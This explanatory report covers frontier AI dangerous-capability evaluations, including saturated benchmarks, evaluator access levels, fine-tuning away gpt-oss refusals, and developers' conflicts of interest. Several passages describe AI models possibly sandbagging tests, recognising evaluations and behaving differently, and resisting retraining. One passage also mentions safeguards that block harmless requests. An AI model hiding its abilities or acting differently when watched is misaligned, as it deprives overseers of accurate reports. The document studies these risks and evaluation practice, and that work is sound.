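The perfect score is an example of saturation, which is when models score so high on a test that it can no longer separate them or show how much further their ability extends. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, gives results for a second ExploitBench set, dated June to August 2026, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% on the original set, so the gap between the models had looked smaller. The newer problems may be harder, or the models' training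 data may have included some of the older flaws or published discussions of them.

The number of attempts also affects the score. On SRE-Bench, which requires a model to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first try and 99.2% within four tries. The higher figure better describes an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. noze also points out that OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards that apply to the public product. This is the right way to measure ability, but the scores don't show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

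OpenAI also had specialists work with GPT-6 Astra on real targets. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the specialists found the model could discover previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, then build working exploits for them. A working exploit for an unknown flaw is more persuasive than a benchmark score because it shows the ability directly, without anyone having to judge whether a score such as 42% is high or low. It remains uncertain how often the model succeeds and how much the specialists helped.

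OpenAI rates cyber ability as Critical if a model meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains GPT-6 Astra's rating by saying that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. No single test covers that much, so OpenAI's staff had to judge whether successes on particular targets were enough to show that the model could do this in "many" systems.

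GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published on November 17, 2026, is also rated Critical, the highest level on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI described it and GPT-6.2 Sol as the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra would have received the same rating whether it was slightly or vastly better than its predecessor, so anyone who wants to know how much the danger has grown has to look at the underlying test results.

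Anthropic reports cyber results separately from its threshold assessments. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card, and Anthropic found no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. The company still chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which also blocks some harmless requests.

### Autonomy: from test tasks to the pace of research

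Tests of autonomy give a model a long technical task to do on its own. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, automatic checks test whether each repair works. Research tasks are more open-ended. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, one of its five tasks was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest provides a clear score and a record of what skilled people have achieved.

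Such tasks leave out much of what researchers do, including working out which problems are worth the effort, deciding how to measure success, and noticing when a promising result is misleading. METR's other tasks for Opus 5.5 included one based on rated conceptual arguments, which tests reasoning that can't be checked by running code.

Saturation is a particular problem here because the thresholds are so high. A model could score near the top of every software test and still fall well short of replacing a research team. Developers have therefore begun to look for effects on their own work. Anthropic surveyed its staff as part of its 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system cards for Anthropic's newer models rely on a measure of the whole company's progress.

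Anthropic gave two reasons for finding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Three weeks later, Anthropic applied the same two tests to Opus 5.5. The new model's research abilities matched or slightly exceeded those of Mythos 5.1, the internal measures still showed no sustained doubling, and the model remained "far from substituting" for the company's researchers.

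A doubling in the pace of progress is hard to measure because staff have to choose a measure of progress, estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, and separate AI's contribution from those of new employees and extra computing power. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used several indicators of research acceleration and also tracked an index of its models' capabilities over time. If AI were greatly speeding up research, the index should eventually climb faster, but only after the better models exist, so any warning would come late.

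Faster work by individuals does not speed up research by the same amount. If half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments to run, AI that makes the coding four times as fast cuts the total to 62.5% of the original time, so the project moves only 1.6 times as fast. An engineer could therefore truthfully report a fourfold gain while the company remained below Anthropic's factor of two. Staff surveyed about their own productivity must also guess how long the work would have taken without AI, which gets harder once they no longer work that way.

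Timing creates another difficulty, because most of a company's staff are still using older models while it builds a new one. METR therefore asked separately whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during Opus 5.5's development and whether using the finished model would do so. Evaluators can answer only the first question by measuring past progress. To answer the second, they have to extrapolate from the model's test results and the first weeks of internal use.

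Anthropic looks for a factor of two, and METR's November estimate was just below that, so whether a model meets the threshold now depends on differences smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The word "sustained" also lets the company decide, to some extent, how long a doubling must last before it counts.

OpenAI reached a positive verdict the same month, rating GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI deserves credit for admitting this. The company called it the first such model it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model had crossed the threshold earlier. OpenAI's High level has a Critical level above it, while Anthropic's threshold describes a model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, so the verdict doesn't show that OpenAI's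 model is a better researcher than Anthropic's.

### Ruling a capability out and assuming it is present

A developer can rule out a dangerous capability if the model fails at a task that anyone using it to cause the harm would need it to do. Ruling out a capability is a strong claim because it covers everything the model could do with better prompting or further training. It also assumes that the model performed as well as it could on the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness, than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz noted that the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than before on the biology tests for OpenAI's High level and made only small progress on those for Critical. He worried that they might be deliberately underperforming, although such small changes could have ordinary causes.

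When a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, it can assume that the model has it and add the safeguards that the threshold requires. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out through testing that the model would give significant help with weapons, so it released the model under the stricter precautions that it then called ASL-3. The decision showed that the tests no longer provided reassurance, but not that the model could actually help a novice make a weapon. A count of "dangerous" models that included Claude Opus 4 would therefore combine suspected capabilities with proven ones.

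OpenAI's wording on cybersecurity became firmer over the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" three models as High. On August 7 it said that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the forthcoming Astra. By September 3 it had decided that GPT-6 Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, a positive finding that the model has dangerous capabilities.

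The wording is not always so consistent. In the summary of its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the body it finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes the threshold, and refers to earlier models that it "conservatively treated" as having passed. The same safeguards apply either way, but somebody who reads only the summary will think the tests proved more than they did.

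Precaution also affects how much testing the public sees. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place. This is sensible for a company deciding what to release, since a more precise answer wouldn't change the safeguards. But it also gives the company less reason to establish how close novices are to being able to make a weapon with AI, which a government or rival developer may want to know.

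Anthropic based its verdicts on novel weapons and automated research on specific weaknesses that experts and staff observed, such as poor judgement and a lack of new ideas, and on an estimate of the company's speed. The verdicts were not precautionary assumptions, nor did they come from a test that the model clearly failed. Verdicts of this kind are the hardest for readers to evaluate because they depend on how reviewers interpreted long sessions with the model and on internal records of the company's research. They could also change quickly if the next model stops making the mistakes that kept its predecessor below the threshold.

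## What can a developer test that an outsider usually cannot?

A developer can test a version of its model that never refuses, train the model further to bring out a dangerous skill, examine its internal workings, and check whether its training data contained the answers to a test. It can also watch the model do real work inside the company. Outsiders get only some of this access, and only if the developer agrees. In experiments, greater access has sometimes raised a model's score from zero to above that of experts and sometimes made almost no difference.

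### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Limited access can cause false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability that the model has, and false positives, where they overestimate what it can do. The paper proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

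| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Answers and raw reasoning; snapshots from training; a helpful-only version; the power to switch off classifiers | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; the probability of each possible output | All internal activations and gradients; retraining towards any goal the evaluator defines |
| Information | System prompt; safeguards; topics included in and excluded from the training data | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | Contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts |
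| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer. Gradients show how small changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would change its output.

Charnock and colleagues interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring at least Level 1 access, but many evaluators have had less. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When their paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried Level 3 model access on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals, training data and companies' own results as "highly limited".

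Extensive access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. For instance, evaluators who can only ask the model questions will struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, even if they have seen all the training data. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so evaluators gain little if a company grants it for only three days.

### Removing refusals and retraining the model

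OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of a developer using its full access to test a model before release. OpenAI planned to let anyone download the model, so it first tried to do what an attacker might do after the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who has expertise in machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further.

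The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of ability on general benchmarks. They then trained one version on biology and another on hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser and practised on specialist datasets. One dataset contained laboratory protocols with errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. The researchers built it because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding such errors.

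In biology, the retrained model sometimes scored far higher than the released one. On long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. An outsider who tested only the released model could have mistaken the zero for a lack of knowledge. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after targeted practice.

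After training on 264 puzzles, the hacking version did only slightly better on professional-level ones, a gain within the margin of error. No version could break through any of the five simulated networks unaided. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

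Even these results don't establish an upper limit on what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they used simple tools. They also did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

An outsider with enough money and skill could now repeat the experiment on gpt-oss. Repeating it on a closed model, or on any model before release, requires the developer's permission. Even with permission, few nonprofits have training software as good as OpenAI's or a million dollars to spend on one experiment, so part of the developer's advantage is its resources.

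Testing a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, provides some of the same information with less work. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, the finished model refused. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version and found that it was far from able to run such a campaign on its own. Access to a model's raw reasoning can also show whether the model failed at a task or decided not to try.

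### Looking inside the model

Access to output probabilities makes a test more precise. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of picking the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 30% directly. One who sees only the answers has to ask the question repeatedly, and after 100 attempts the estimate will typically be off by four or five percentage points. Access matters most when time is short or each run is expensive.

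Activations could help evaluators find abilities that a model hides. Researchers study this with "password-locked" models, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier study in which prompting and retraining could recover hidden abilities, but altering the activations could not. The new paper reports that a better way of altering them recovers multiple-choice reasoning as well as retraining does in eleven such models. The new method also recovered hidden coding ability in three models specialised for code.

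An outsider with ordinary access can only ask a model questions, and so could neither retrain it nor alter its activations. But the eleven models were small (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), and researchers had hidden their abilities on purpose. A frontier model that had learned on its own to underperform might hide its abilities differently, or even resist retraining. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines such resistance in a simulation of OpenAI's biology set-up.

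Anthropic has used internal access to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far. Another Anthropic system card describes experiments that suppress such representations. If a model behaves differently when it can't tell that it is in a test, its ordinary test results are misleading. An outsider who sees only the model's answers can look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test", but will miss a model that recognises the test without mentioning it.

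### Computing budgets

Developers own a great deal of computing power and can let a model work on a problem for as long as they like. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this changes scores. The researchers gave models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual, counted in tokens (the short pieces of text models read and write), and let them submit answers repeatedly. Most of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, which shows that a well-funded outsider can also run expensive tests.

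| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | New budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
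| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The researchers also used data from two of the institute's cyber tests, which, unlike these five benchmarks, test a dangerous capability. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped much earlier would have underestimated most of these models. The error is growing because newer models make better use of large token budgets.

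Large budgets can also produce false positives. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, and in some runs they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, retrying added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but would be much less so for a novice following a biology protocol, who may not learn of a mistake for weeks.

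More computing doesn't always improve a model's score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a substantially larger budget made almost no difference to one model's success on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher on a test of defensive security work. Models often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the important evidence. A score at a single budget is therefore hard to interpret, whoever produces it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the score changes as the budget grows.

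### Training data, time and internal use

Access to training data helps mainly to avoid false positives. If a model has seen a test's answers in training, a high score may show only that it remembers them. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. The drawing seemed impressive, but a web page of TikZ animal drawings was already public, and outsiders couldn't check how many were in the training data.

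An outsider can reduce this problem by writing new questions and keeping them secret. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, asking scientists to write down laboratory procedures that they had used but that nobody could find online. But only someone who knows what went into the training data can test what effect it had. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss but had not done so for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests once both models had stopped refusing. It didn't, which suggests that the reduction did little to make gpt-oss safer.

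A developer can start testing months before release, while the model is still in training. Outsiders given one to three weeks can run existing tests and try obvious prompts, but they usually lack time to design new tests or investigate failures.

A drawback of starting early is that the model may change before release. The AI Security Institute tested two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. If the institute had received only the older snapshot, its results would have understated the model's capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version of a model an identifier, so that evaluators can tell whether they tested the one that customers use. The identifier need not reveal anything else about the model.

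Developers can also learn from how their own staff use a model. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 drew on monitoring of the model inside the company, and its conclusions about automated research depend on internal records of the pace of that research. These records show the model doing real work, so they avoid the problem of artificial tests. They are less useful for assessing biological and cyberattack capabilities, since employees are not trying to make weapons. Charnock and colleagues list many kinds of information that a developer could share with evaluators, but not records of this kind.

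### Having access and using it

These advantages can make a developer's evidence better than an outsider's, but a reader still needs to know which tests the developer ran, how hard it tried and what it left out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities". Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that OpenAI was the only company to have committed to testing model versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. Adler could not tell from public reports whether OpenAI was keeping that commitment.

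The gpt-oss study did include such testing, but OpenAI had a special reason to do it, because anyone would soon be able to retrain the model. The company also chose which capabilities to train for. It left out AI self-improvement because it judged that gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and that a little extra training was unlikely to help much. That judgment was probably right, but OpenAI did not test it.

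Outsiders with limited access improved the study. OpenAI showed METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang a draft and unpublished details of its methods, then answered their questions for an hour. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. METR (2025) had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one.

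This test was especially important because o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests. METR therefore asked what results would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. Without those thresholds, the reviewers could not check whether the experiment's results supported the rating, although they could still improve the experiment.

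### Why developers limit access, and what could be done

Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about outside access. A stolen copy of the weights would give a competitor or hostile government the whole model, without its safeguards. Even output probabilities can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used them to work out details of a model's internal structure. Companies also worry that an evaluator who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another. Sharing training data can expose a company to privacy and copyright claims.

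Some of the information is dangerous in itself. A full transcript of a biology test might name pathogens, and a report on safeguards might explain how to get around them. An evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only model, for instance to plan a cyberattack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that secrecy may limit the spread of hazardous information but also makes the quality of the tests harder to verify.

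Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, often in the busy weeks before a release. OpenAI told the gpt-oss reviewers that it would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

The risk of theft is a strong argument against handing over the weights, but a much weaker one against other kinds of access. An evaluator can retrain a model or read its activations through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Giving evaluators more time and a version identifier reveals hardly any secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, on-site reading rooms for documents and a single staff member to coordinate the work. They conclude that developers can already provide Level 2 access. OpenAI and Anthropic have provided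 parts of it by giving British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards and unpublished details of how those safeguards work.

More technical remedies are less ready for use. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that could run a test without showing the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator. In an early demonstration, it could run only standard benchmarks, and the evaluator still learned the model's architecture. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method that could let a developer prove a claim about a model without revealing the model, but existing proposals assume the developer can see the whole audit.

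That assumption is a problem because evaluators need secrecy too. When they test a model through the developer's own interface, the company can record their questions and could train later models on them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and changed the engine's controls. An AI company wouldn't need to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is happening. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using a trusted intermediary who could see both sides' information, but developers would have to give up some control.

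Confidentiality agreements are the simplest remedy and are already common, though they can restrict what evaluators publish. METR signed one for the gpt-oss review and had to submit its text to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions did not change. However, its discussion of the undisclosed thresholds originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. METR removed the comparison at OpenAI's request because the company considers such drafts confidential.

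## Does the conflict of interest distort what developers report?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may have to delay the release, build safeguards that also block harmless requests, and spend more on protecting the model's weights from theft. The finding can also worry investors, and it creates a record that a court could use if somebody later misuses the model. A developer that finds nothing avoids these problems, and most of the harm from a missed hazard would fall on other people. The developer with these incentives also chooses most of the tests, runs them and interprets the results.

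There is suggestive evidence, but no proof, that the conflict of interest has distorted published results. Developers have published safety conclusions without explaining how their results supported them, and Anthropic has reworded thresholds as its models approached them. But developers have also published embarrassing facts about themselves, and a lack of time or good methods would cause many of the same faults.

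### How bias could enter without a false statement

A developer can decide that a model needs little testing. In May 2026 Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Claude Opus 4.8, without expert red-teaming or an uplift trial, because it judged the model no more capable overall than the earlier Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of those tests, one on getting DNA orders past safety screening and one on predicting the function of RNA sequences. Two better scores don't refute a claim about overall ability, but human testers could have investigated them.

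A system card can describe the public product accurately and still leave out a riskier version that employees use. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. He is concerned that models run inside the companies with important safeguards switched off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

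The conflict of interest can also distort results less visibly, through how hard a developer tries to elicit a model's capabilities. A team that gets a disappointing score on a coding benchmark has a commercial reason to fix the prompts and try again. It lacks that incentive after a low score on a weapons test, because the low score is good for the company. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

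Ambiguous results leave more room for judgement. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a crop-disease exercise like the one it later ran for Mythos 5.1, and two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outscored all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model could replace scarce experts, but still concluded that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons, citing its weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic also argued that AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests, and so gave less weight to impressive results from short exercises. That argument may well be right, but a company could use it to discount almost any alarming result.

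*Review of the CB risk determination*, written outside Anthropic, agrees with the company that the later Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross the same threshold, but criticises how heavily that decision depended on a few experts' subjective judgements. This is some evidence that Anthropic interpreted its results fairly, although the reviewers used only the results it had published.

A company can also publish late or leave something out. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges that Anthropic's policy at the time required it to publish a discussion of the model's risks within 30 days of some kinds of internal use, and that Anthropic missed the deadline. Whether the allegation is correct depends on how one reads the policy, which Anthropic wrote and interprets.

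Readers could allow for bias more easily if they knew who had paid for a test and how the testers were chosen. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed each of nine kinds of context. Information about selection and payment averaged 0.15, the lowest of the nine. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute all scored zero on it, so the omission is not limited to developers.

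### Reasons to exaggerate the danger

Developers can also gain from a frightening result. A model that finds unknown flaws in a web browser is valuable to security teams, so a warning about its hacking ability is also an advertisement. This incentive is probably stronger in cybersecurity, where customers want to buy something close to the dangerous ability, than in biology, where there is hardly any legitimate market for helping novices make weapons. One would therefore expect developers to exaggerate more about hacking and understate more about biology.

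A high rating is also less of a setback for a developer than it might seem. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and still released it, with safeguards, so it could have chosen the rating to impress people or because it was accurate. Outside tests are needed to determine whether Anthropic overstated Mythos Preview's hacking ability when it withheld the model.

Alarm about dangerous capabilities can build support for regulation that burdens a developer's rivals. Anthropic's regulatory proposal only partly fits the suspicion that developers raise alarm for this reason. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended obligations for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those rules would bind Anthropic and exempt small competitors, so they would be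 a poor way to keep newcomers out. They could still favour Anthropic over a large rival that had spent less on safety.

Developers' incentives to understate and to overstate their models' hazards are unlikely to cancel out exactly. A company might understate one hazard and overstate another, and a reader who sees only the final rating can't tell which incentive was stronger.

### Stein-Perlman's audit of the 2025 reports

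In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified their claims that their models were safe enough. He found that the published results mostly did not support those claims. His main complaint was that the companies reported strong scores and then declared the model safe without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion.

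OpenAI's biology results for o3 are his clearest case. The model did well on one of four tests, which OpenAI described as close to saturation, and matched or substantially beat experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain why these scores put o3 just below its High threshold, or what score would have put it above. When METR asked a similar question about gpt-oss later that year, OpenAI said it had thresholds but did not disclose them.

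The other companies' biology reports had the same gap. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon, but it gave results only from six multiple-choice tests, without a human score for comparison. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but cleared Claude Sonnet 4. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was less capable than Opus, which does not show that Sonnet was safe. Anthropic had also said of an earlier model that one biology benchmark was too saturated to rule out danger, but it did not repeat this warning for the Claude 4 models.

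OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on such puzzles to be dangerous, but it did not say how well they would have to do. Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, so Stein-Perlman's only objection to that evaluation was that the company did not state its thresholds.

He also argued that companies were underestimating their models. On a subset of the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, Anthropic recorded 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already recorded 0.51 for the older version, and this differed from Anthropic's score by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two versions differed from each other. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. Google DeepMind first reported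 about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

These examples do not show how common the problem was. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his cases of poor elicitation because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. A company's failure to explain a conclusion doesn't prove that the conclusion was wrong. Google DeepMind published a correction that made its model look more capable, which a company set on hiding dangerous abilities would have had no reason to do. The audit does show that three leading developers asked the public to accept important safety judgements without giving the reasoning behind them.

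The companies did not always interpret uncertain results in their own favour. For example, Anthropic described its safeguards for Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds in 2026

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026.

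| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps people to make and use such weapons | Substitutes for scarce expertise, so that a team need not recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
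| Potential damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic described this in the Opus 4.8 system card as a clarification of what it had always meant. It argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. But that would be equally true if Anthropic had made the threshold harder to reach. If a model could cross the old threshold and stay below the new one, the change was more than a clarification.

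Mythos 5 may be such a model. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the old wording. It still judged the model to be below the new threshold, but said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic did not say whether the model could help cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19, which the old threshold also required.

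Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy. He is right that it demands much more of the model, but "strictly" is slightly too strong because the new wording extends to less destructive weapons. He also points out that the policy document calls the change a revision, which is more accurate than "clarification".

The rewording did not let Anthropic avoid many safeguards. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and share recommendations with policymakers. It added new biology restrictions to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, even though it had judged the model below the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses this case to argue for formal warning levels below the main threshold, because companies already make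 important decisions about models below it.

A positive finding would have been more awkward for Anthropic on security. The company recommends that developers with models above this threshold prevent even well-resourced attackers from misusing stolen weights. But it admitted that a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

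Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research twice in one year. The February version described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the output per researcher or twice the overall rate of progress. In April Anthropic chose the overall rate, which is harder to double because better-equipped researchers still have to wait for experiments.

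The July version also excludes the case where progress would have slowed to half its previous rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall pace is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace gives little reason to expect that. This argument is coherent, but it also means that AI could be doing much of the work of building new models without triggering the threshold.

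All three changes made a threshold's main requirement harder for a model to meet. That would fit a company trying to avoid an inconvenient finding, but it would also fit Anthropic having written its first thresholds too broadly and found out only when models came close to them. The pattern is visible because Anthropic published each change with a dated explanation.

Anthropic has not always been clear about changes to its safety policy. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next danger level before building models that reached the current one. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the company for not flagging this in its main version history. The online entry for that version still does not mention the change, although the changelog in Anthropic's current policy does.

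In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to add protections if a model seems dangerous but is technically below it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he objects that a promise made in advance is supposed to bind a company when it is under pressure to release, which is when it will find reasons to make an exception.

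Developers may find it easier to report dangerous capabilities honestly when their commitments are weaker. Anthropic's earlier policy required certain safeguards once a model crossed a threshold, regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026 the company separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace of development. Finding that a model has crossed a threshold now commits Anthropic to less, so the company has less reason to avoid that finding. GovAI preferred honesty about competitive pressure to promises that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

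### The comparison with industry-funded medical research

Medicine has much better data on whether a sponsor's interests affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

Compared with other studies, manufacturers' studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions agreed with their own results 0.83 times as often (0.70 to 0.98), which resembles Stein-Perlman's complaint about AI companies.

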